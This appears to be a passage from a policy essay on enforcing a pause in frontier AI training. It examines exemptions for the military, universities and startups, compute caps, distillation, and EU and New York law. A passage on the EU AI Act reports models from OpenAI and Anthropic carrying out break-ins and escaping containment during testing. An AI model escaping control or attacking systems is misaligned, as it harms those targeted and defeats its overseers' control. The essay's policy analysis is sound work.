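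The inspectors would need security clearance, engineering skills and a boss outside the defence ministry. Barnett and colleagues judge that no technological obstacle prevents periodic inspections of data centres. The United States has a rough model in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear weapons sites. Its cleared civilian staff can enter the sites, but the board can only make recommendations, and an AI inspectorate would also need the power to stop a training run. When the Energy Department tried to restrict the board's access in 2018, Congress strengthened the board's legal rights the following year.

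Reports to the legislature are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Congress knew about the work that survived Total Information Awareness because it had approved the classified annex. American law also lets the defence secretary limit reports on the most secret military programmes to the leaders of a few committees. A pause law could forbid such limits for AI training and require the programme to publish its total compute every quarter while keeping the details secret. Reports to Congress would still not reassure Beijing, which would want its own inspectors or measurements it could check.

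A six-month pause seems better without a military exemption, because the armed forces could keep using the models they already had. In a pause of several years, a government would probably demand some way to keep its defences up to date. A small, shrinking training quota inside one inspected programme would be safer than a waiver improvised during a crisis. The government should also keep every model trained under the quota and bar contractors from using those models, or the methods behind them, in commercial products. Otherwise, companies will compete for defence work to get a head start.

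## Universities and published research

Universities look the least dangerous of the organisations that might ask for an exemption, because few have the chips to train a frontier model. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s, which was large for a university. That cluster would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders bill. One exception is Isambard-AI, a British national computer at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s and could reach the threshold in under two months. At most universities, an enforcer has more reason to worry about papers, graduates and corporate partners than about models.

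### How university work reaches companies

Some of the methods that make training more efficient came from universities. Researchers in Freiburg published AdamW, a widely used rule for adjusting a model's parameters, in 2017. FlashAttention, which came mostly from Stanford in 2022, rearranges a central calculation in the Transformer so that chips spend less time moving data. Anyone can read these papers and download the code, so a company under a pause could get more out of its permitted compute without doing research of its own.

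Universities also train the people who build frontier models. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, as Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023.

Money and staff also move from companies to universities. In 2017 IBM promised $240 million over ten years for a joint laboratory with MIT, and Yann LeCun was for years both a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. These arrangements are legal and often useful. But if a pause exempted universities as institutions, a company could lend one of them 5,000 chips, arrange part-time professorships for its senior researchers and carry on much as before, needing only a contract that gave it the results early. Exempting non-profits would be no safer, since OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory.

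### What academics would ask for

Academics would probably want to study the safety of existing models, train small ones, publish freely and use public computers. Some would also want to keep their corporate partners. In the opinion piece *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, Miller, an associate professor, asked New York's politicians to support collaboration with industry and protect open-source research.

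The case for exempting safety research is strong. If a pause is supposed to last until AI is safe, researchers have to work out how to make it safe, and much of that work needs little computing power. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a finished model. Others build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault such as deceptiveness, to learn how the fault arises and whether tests detect it. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or six H100s for a month, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. University researchers can also publish results that embarrass a developer, which may be harder for the developer's own staff.

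Access to public computers would add little work for the enforcer if the machines were in the chip registry. The government could also rent some of the chips that a pause left idle and lend them to safety researchers.

Small models in general are harder to regulate. A model trained on a few chips is harmless by frontier standards, but the experiment may produce a method that makes a much larger model cheaper to train.

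### What a compute cap would leave possible

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could. The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

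He then counted how many of the 36 a cap would have ruled out. Limiting researchers to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. The figures in his appendix give these counts for other limits.

| Cap on compute | Innovations that fit under it, out of 36 | H100s that reach the cap in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 (50%) | about 1 |
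| 10^22 FLOP | 24 (67%) | about 10 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 (81%) | about 100 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 (100%) | about 1,000 |

Nine of the innovations took almost no compute in total. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so the inventors did not have to train a whole model to show that the innovation worked. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A limit on chips would have stopped that work, but a limit on total FLOP would not have.

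Barnett classifies seven of the 36 methods as academic and the rest as industrial. Six of the seven academic methods took less than 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the Sanders threshold. A cap low enough to make a university's models harmless would therefore barely affect its output of methods. Universities normally produce fewer methods than companies do, but their output would matter more in a pause that restricted research at companies but not at universities.

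Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count is a rough guide because it weights every innovation equally, when a few may account for most of the gain. It also leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at large scale, leading companies' secret methods and everything after pre-training. Including failures and large tests would raise the compute figures. But researchers short of compute would abandon weak ideas sooner and look for ideas that need less of it.

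The compute used to develop each new method has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine methods that used almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to slow progress. People in the industry also say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Under a cap, universities might therefore produce many promising methods that nobody could lawfully test at full size. A company could collect them and test them all as soon as the pause ended.

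### Restricting the research itself

In his 2026 paper on how governments could lose control of AI, Barnett argues that any pause of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well as on compute. Scher examines how inspectors could check compliance with such limits. He does not settle which research to prohibit, but his examples are work that makes general-purpose frontier models more capable, better ways to train a model across scattered chips, and possibly the design of AI chips. Following MIRI's draft treaty, he separates research that a government bans from "controlled" research that continues under monitoring.

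Scher lists 28 measures, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations. Two would directly affect university researchers. Those in controlled fields would register their plans before starting, much as researchers already do for experiments on people, and would submit their results for review before publication. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for anyone who skipped it to claim ignorance.

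Reviewers would often struggle to predict what an idea would lead to. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human preferences, which they saw partly as safety work. A review panel at the time would probably have approved the paper. Five years later the technique helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT.

The United States has precedents for controlling publication. The law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of sensitive patent applications. But many computer scientists are used to posting their papers and code online without asking anyone.

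Under another of Scher's measures, inspectors would review the training code on large registered clusters for unfamiliar methods, so they would not need to search for researchers. A secret laboratory might still discover a new method, but a company that used it on those clusters would risk exposing it. The reviews would not help against someone who also had a large hidden cluster.

Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, so interviewing them is feasible. He guesses that criminalising their research would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If efficiency had been improving tenfold a year and progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent would reduce the gain to about 26 per cent a year. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining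 researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

### Why controlling ideas may fail

A cluster of eight H100s is enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. Some academics would continue their research because they believed in open science, though Scher expects them to progress slowly unless they stumble on an entirely new approach. A useful idea can fit on one page, a domestic rule would not bind foreign universities, and researchers can emigrate. In the United States, a ban on publishing would invite a free-speech lawsuit. If AI systems come to do most of the research, monitoring researchers will achieve much less.

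The controls would be seriously intrusive even if they worked. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, but monitoring their computers and research would need much more development. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, officials might delay approving the plans of professors who criticised the pause.

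These objections are stronger against a broad ban than a narrow one. A government could slow progress without stopping every private experiment. If it stopped grants, conferences and open publication on a short list of topics, people who continued the research privately would each have to rediscover what the others already knew. Even a narrow ban is hard to justify in a six-month pause, because legislators can allow for algorithmic progress by setting the compute threshold a few times lower at the start. That would be harder to do for a pause of several years, so the case for restricting a few lines of research is much stronger then.

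### Research exemptions in the EU and New York

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) examines the two exemptions for research in the EU's AI Act. One covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Companies can use this second exemption as freely as universities can.

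The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led European officials and lawyers to argue about how far the pre-release exemption reaches. According to MLex (2026), the European Commission said that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

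In October the AI Office demanded information from both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin reported in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that lawyers thought the exemption put testing outside the Act. A Commission official partly agreed, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company could go on developing a model outside the Act as long as it kept the model securely contained.

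The Commission may still take a stricter view. It could open formal cases in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

The exemption for purely scientific models is narrower but also hard to apply. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require universities to have a commercial partner, and that researchers often cannot tell whether their work will become a product. A company might claim the exemption by calling a project scientific at first, then announce a commercial purpose later. But a university that bought a commercial cancer-detection system and used it only for research would not qualify, because the seller had not developed it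 solely for science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) also argues that the Act's exceptions often fail to fit the way AI researchers work.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, borrows a better test from EU chemicals law, which gives scientific research special treatment if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. The law deals with product development separately. By analogy, Pistillo would look at the scale and purpose of AI research. Research on model organisms and interpretability would usually qualify, while work to improve a company's models or training methods would not, even if the company called it science. In a pause, a FLOP limit could replace the one-tonne limit, and inspectors could check it more easily than they could check anyone's intentions.

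New York's RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing centre shared by several New York universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's equivalent law has no university exemption. The New York State Senate text of 2025 exempted universities only "to the extent" that they were doing academic research, so the exemption depended on the work as well as the institution.

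Under that text, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient took on the legal duties, as Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains. But a university that kept one minor right and licensed the rest to a company might not have triggered the clause. This gap hardly matters in a law about safety plans and incident reports, but in a pause it could be worth billions. The AI Alliance, whose founders include IBM and Meta, has already complained in its *RAISE Act Campaign* that the bill exempted universities but not research and development or internal use.

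### Three pauses in biology

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals through the air. The pause on this "gain-of-function" research lasted until December 2017. It initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health let 10 of them resume before the pause ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. Officials could grant an exemption if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of those projects may well have deserved one, since MERS was killing people at the time.

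The definition of what the pause covered also caused trouble. In 2016 the NIH decided that bat coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan fell outside the pause, provided they stopped if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, a condition EcoHealth itself had proposed. In 2021 the NIH said the group had failed to report a relevant result immediately, which EcoHealth disputed.

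An earlier attempt to control publication in the same field lasted only a few months. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, and journals published both by the end of June.

When the US government restricted only its own funding for stem-cell research, the work continued with private and state money. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. His administration said there were more than 60, but only about 21 ever became available to researchers. Research on newer lines remained legal if the money came from elsewhere. In 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced 17 new lines, paid for privately, and that November California's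 voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Over ten years that was about $300 million a year, though not all of it was for embryonic cells, compared with about $42 million that the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2007.

The replacement was slow and incomplete. Lawsuits delayed most of California's money until 2007, and universities had to keep federally funded equipment away from the newer stem cell lines, so some built separate laboratories. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. AI companies could replace lost federal grants much faster than California did, so a pause that only withdrew public funding would hardly affect them.

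The moratorium on recombinant DNA research had no legal force. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. One could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the risk. The NIH turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. No laboratory has been shown to have broken the moratorium, but nobody inspected laboratories for compliance.

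The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments held better partly because the scientists who knew the technique best had asked for it themselves. It covered only a few experiments, and researchers had to wait only seven months for the meeting that would decide what came next. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on NIH grants, and colleagues would probably have heard about a violation. By contrast, the government imposed the gain-of-function pause on researchers who disagreed about the danger, and many stem-cell scientists thought Bush's restriction was wrong.

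Money also mattered. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but Genentech, the first company built on it, was not founded until 1976. Discipline weakened once researchers were racing to make a product. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and started again. AI is already far more commercial than biology was in 1977, so the 1974 moratorium is a better model for a short agreement among academics than for a long pause that includes companies.

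### Keeping an academic exemption academic

A pause law should exempt particular projects rather than whole universities. For example, it could allow each project up to 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the Sanders threshold and about what 100 H100s can do in a month. That would cover most interpretability work and model organisms. Borrowed chips, free cloud credits and any follow-up project that built on the same model would have to count toward the cap. But 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations would fit under it, so in a long pause the exemption would also need to exclude research on cheaper general-purpose training and on training across scattered sites.

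Companies should get the results at the same time as everyone else. The law could forbid sponsors from buying early access or exclusive licences, and bar any commercial use of a model trained under the exemption. A company that acquired any rights to such a model would become subject to the pause as if it had trained the model itself. Corporate donations could go into a common fund, and the regulator or an independent council could choose the projects, so that a company could not pay a university to continue the company's own research programme.

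Dual appointments need a separate rule. Researchers who used exempt compute could not also work on model development at a company, and they would have to wait, perhaps six months, before taking such a job. This would be a sacrifice for people whose salaries might triple in industry, and some would refuse to join exempt projects because of it. University computers would go into the chip registry like everyone else's, and a named official would sign for the work done on them.

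Universities have a lot to lose by cheating. American universities spent about $60 billion of federal research money in 2023, and a law could suspend a university's grants if its managers knowingly sheltered a company's banned project. Larger safety studies, including those that modify a frontier model, could run on inspected government computers after a panel approved them. The panel would need to include some working AI researchers, none of them paid by a developer, and to decide within perhaps 30 days. It should publish every approval with the project's sponsors and total compute, so that outsiders would notice if exceptions began to undermine the pause.

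## Startups and exemptions for small developers

A university can support itself through a pause with grants and tuition fees. A startup usually lives on an investment that lasts about two years, so a founder who obeys a long pause may have to close the company or move it into another business. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and rely on one or two growing fast enough to cover the losses on the rest, so they have little interest in a company that isn't growing, even if it has money in the bank.

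A founder also has little to lose from a fine. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the Sanders bill, takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $17 million at $2.50 an hour. A startup with $30 million that spent $17 million on a forbidden run would have $13 million left to pay a fine. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss from any fine is at most $6.5 million. If the model raised the company's value from $200 million to $2 billion, its shareholders would consider the run an excellent bet.

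A pause would also give startups a rare chance to catch up, because the leading developers would stop advancing. Startups could do some of this legally, since a compute threshold exempts smaller projects.

Founders can fairly complain that the leaders would keep their customers and finished models, while startups could not train the models they need to compete. Compliance also costs a small company relatively more. Five specialists at $300,000 each would use 5 per cent of a $30 million budget every year, but only about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argued in The Blaze (2026) that large firms absorb such costs more easily, though he gave no figures.

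Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can reduce competition. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. Just after the law took effect in May 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15 per cent, and the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. The number of suppliers per site recovered within the year. A pause would last longer and forbid much more, so its effect on competition could be larger.

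### Size limits in current laws

Legislatures often respond to this complaint by exempting small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of American labour law, which spares many businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from record-keeping. The AI laws set a revenue threshold a thousand times higher. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 uses the same two tests, and the federal draft bill described by the Office of Rep. Trahan uses the same revenue threshold.

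Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, smaller companies that pass the compute threshold must still publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the clause on fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, mentions only large frontier developers.

California and New York both changed their size thresholds while drafting their laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that a committee first added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's threshold was originally based on compute spending. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended Act replaced this with revenue.

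Revenue is a bad test for a pause, though it makes sense for a law about paperwork, because a company with more income can afford more compliance staff. An AI company can raise billions of dollars before it earns much. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million in 2022, so it would have counted as small when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, unless a court had treated Microsoft as its affiliate.

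The words "preceding calendar year" make the test even weaker. A company founded in January 2027 with no affiliates could not become a large developer until January 2028, however much it sold in 2027, so a one-year pause with this exemption might never apply to it.

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but states that their models may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Coverage is easier to predict from compute and capital than from revenue, because a developer knows both before training begins.

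### How different tests classify one company

A hypothetical company has 60 employees and annual revenue of $5 million. It raised $2 billion last year and has spent $150 million on computing, mostly for experiments. It now plans to rent chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $35 million.

| Test | Line | Result | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million in the previous year, as in New York and California | Exempt | Put off sales |
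| Staff and turnover | Under 250 staff and at most €50 million, as in the EU's definition of smaller firms | Exempt | Use contractors |
| Compute for one model | 10^25 FLOP, as in the Sanders bill | Covered | Build on somebody else's model |
| Compute for one model | 10^26 FLOP, as in New York and California | Exempt | None needed |
| Total spending on compute | $100 million, as in New York's first version | Covered | Accept free cloud credits |
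| Capital raised | $500 million, an invented figure | Covered | Borrow, or take payment in chips |

The compute test is the only one of these that measures the forbidden activity directly. A test based on capital raised gives the earliest warning, because the enforcer can learn of the money before the company rents any chips. But it would also cover battery makers and drug companies, so the law would have to apply it only to companies developing general-purpose AI. A test based on total spending can reveal a large research programme in which no single training run crosses the compute threshold, but the spending limit needs regular revision because a dollar buys more compute each year.

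*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, partly because several thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have failed to cover those models. Regulating companies works well for requiring them to disclose their records. A ban that applies only to certain companies is riskier, because they can move the work to a company the law doesn't cover.

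I would therefore apply the training ban to everyone above the compute threshold, with no exemption for small companies, and use capital and spending to decide who has to register. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds on similar grounds. Registration does little harm even if the threshold is crude, but rules that restrict what a developer may do require weighing benefits and drawbacks more carefully.

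### What French firms did at 50 employees

Wherever a legislature sets the threshold, some companies will arrange to stay below it. France offers unusually good evidence because many of its labour rules, including duties to set up a works council and share profits, began at 50 employees. In a 2016 paper on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. In one year shown in the paper, more than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

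So a fairly modest cost changed how thousands of firms grew, or at least how they reported their size. Askenazy and colleagues later compared the firms' own declarations with payroll records and found much less bunching in the payroll data. Many firms had apparently hired a fiftieth employee without declaring the hire.

An AI developer would lose far more by crossing a pause threshold than a French manufacturer lost by reaching 50 employees, so an enforcer should expect both responses. Misreporting would be easy at present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Britain, the EU and the United States have all relied on developers to report their own compute. None has an independent technical way to check those figures, or to detect whether a developer has avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run between reporting areas.

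An agency could at least audit the projects nearest the compute threshold. If it inspected every declared run above half the threshold, a company reporting 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to show its job logs and cloud bills. A startup using a tenth of the threshold could file a one-page form.

### Moving a large company's project into a small one

A large developer could also set up its own startup. Suppose it keeps 19 per cent of the shares, sends forty researchers to the startup with a promise that they can return, supplies cloud credits and receives an exclusive licence to whatever they produce. The startup has no revenue and few staff, and its founder holds a majority of the votes, so a simple test of common control might miss its link to the developer.

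The project could then continue lawfully under a rule that exempts small companies. Even without an exemption, the large developer would still benefit, because if the startup is caught breaking the law, any fine is limited to the startup's assets, and the parent may already have the results.

Some large companies have hired startups' staff and licensed their technology without buying the startups outright. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said his agency was examining whether companies were using such hiring to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions,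 FTC Chief Says* (2026). In June he told a conference that the companies in some unusual deals believe they don't have to notify the agency, and that completed deals are hard to undo, MLex (2026) reported.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a firmer view of the Inflection deal. It decided in September 2024 that moving a team and its know-how could count as a merger, although it allowed the deal to stand. Under a pause law that applied similar reasoning, a small company would share a large developer's compute limit if the developer had supplied most of the company's money or chips, sent it a large part of its own technical team, or bought exclusive or early rights to the company's work. The parties would have to notify the enforcer before the deal closed, because the transfer of researchers' knowledge cannot be reversed.

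New York's law has a useful definition of "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert" and so could cover a developer and a nominally independent startup. The law also requires privately held large developers to list every owner with a stake of 5 per cent or more. A pause law would need to require the same list from well-funded small companies.

The rule about staff could hurt honest founders. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and a test based only on former employers would have treated their company as an OpenAI project. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A fairer rule would let researchers move freely and look for other ties to the old employer, such as a right to return to it, computers shared with it or a licence letting it use the startup's work. A startup with none of these ties would keep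 its own limit.

### Learning from another company's model

A startup can save most of the cost of developing a model by building on somebody else's. It can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further. It can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper versions.

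DeepSeek did both in January 2025. It took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on answers from its own R1 model. The student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1, and 62.1 per cent against 71.5 per cent on a test of difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data for such an exercise at around 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that step took

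6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100, rented for roughly $1,300, could do it in about three weeks. That figure excludes the cost of producing the answers and of Alibaba's original training, which took thousands of times more compute. But a startup that downloads the model doesn't pay for that training.

Distillation has limits. The smallest student model in the same series, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent on AIME. Student models may also do worse on tests they were not trained for, and they usually need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Looking at broader sets of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten, and calls its evidence patchy.

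In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and said that distillation had made their development significantly faster and cheaper (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The report's summary does not quantify the saving. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (The Standard, *China taps US AI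 models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

Anthropic and the American government both have reasons to stress copying over Chinese skill, so the claim that copying is the main reason for Chinese companies' progress deserves some doubt. The evidence for the scale of the copying is stronger. A domestic startup could copy more easily than the Chinese companies did because it could open an ordinary account, although the leading developers' terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Those developers would still be selling their models' answers during a pause on training, so the material for copying would remain available.

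### How close open models are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in October, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. I would put more weight on the private benchmarks, because developers can tune a model to a public test.

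Open-weight developers also use much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's combined index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, much less confidently, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. Distillation probably explains only part of that elevenfold difference, because methods in general had improved.

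Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold in the Sanders bill. Even if the law also counted the compute used to train the models a new model was built from, a startup could download Kimi K2.5 and train it with another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $7 million. Several small companies might come close to the best publicly available models within a year of a pause starting, without breaking the rule. Going further would be harder because they would have no better models to copy.

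If the government only wants to prevent models stronger than today's, catching up through distillation does limited harm. If it fears that many companies will end up one large training run away from a dangerous model, or that criminals will strip the safeguards from open weights, it would need to act on distillation as well. A leading developer can slow distillation by withholding its best model from customers, but it then gives up revenue that would sustain it during the pause.

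Counting all of the teacher's training compute towards the student would cover too many models, because the internet is full of AI-written text and almost any new model learns from some of it. The first version of New York's Act was narrower. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended Act has no such clause, though a $1,300 training step would have fallen far below the $5 million threshold anyway.

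A pause law could forbid anyone from deliberately collecting a covered model's answers on a large scale to train a general-purpose competitor. It could also require companies that sell access to the model to report customers who seem to be doing this. Anthropic's experience with 24,000 accounts suggests that this would work only if sellers also checked who their large customers were.

### The charge that a pause protects incumbents

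Startups have fought even modest AI rules. In November 2023, during the final talks on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose models. The French startup Mistral, then about seven months old, had lobbied for lighter treatment. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also held shares in the company. Negotiators kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which spared every model Mistral had released. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for supporting a European champion had also benefited a large American company. By that summer, Mistral had a model trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute, according to outside estimates.

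California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Hardly any startup had such a model, yet the startup investor Y Combinator and more than a hundred startups opposed an early version. Many startups build on open-weight models from larger firms, and critics feared that new liability would stop those firms from publishing them, a concern that favored a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought it was too narrow, since it covered only the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

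In September 2026, the debate turned to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown and an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chair Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said this was his personal opinion. It also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

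The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive. The leading companies spend enormous sums on training to stay ahead of one another, and a joint slowdown would let them cut that spending without fear of being overtaken. This is a serious point, and it applies to a compulsory pause too. But a compulsory pause needs no private agreement between competitors, so it avoids the combination that Ferguson attacked. It also stops the leaders first, while smaller rivals may keep working below the threshold, so it is a poor way to protect the leaders from those rivals.

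Supporters of compute thresholds reply that such rules hardly affect startups. Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that, as of February 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The reply is strong for a short pause but weaker for a long one. Belfield wants his threshold to rise over time so that it keeps affecting only a few systems, whereas a pause threshold has to fall. If the pause threshold fell to 10^23 FLOP after two years, renting enough compute to reach it would cost about $170,000 at today's prices, which many startups can afford. The pause would then restrict small companies as well as large ones, and the leading companies would still have their customers.

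A government planning a long pause could soften the effect on small developers without exempting anyone from the training ban. It could keep the forms short for small projects, pay for their audits, and let every developer apply to resume on the same day, with no preference for those that were ahead. To prevent violations, it should rely mainly on cloud companies to check large computing jobs. Most startups rent their chips, so a cloud company can stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, and can afford a fine if it ignores one.

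## Capital, chips and researchers that move abroad

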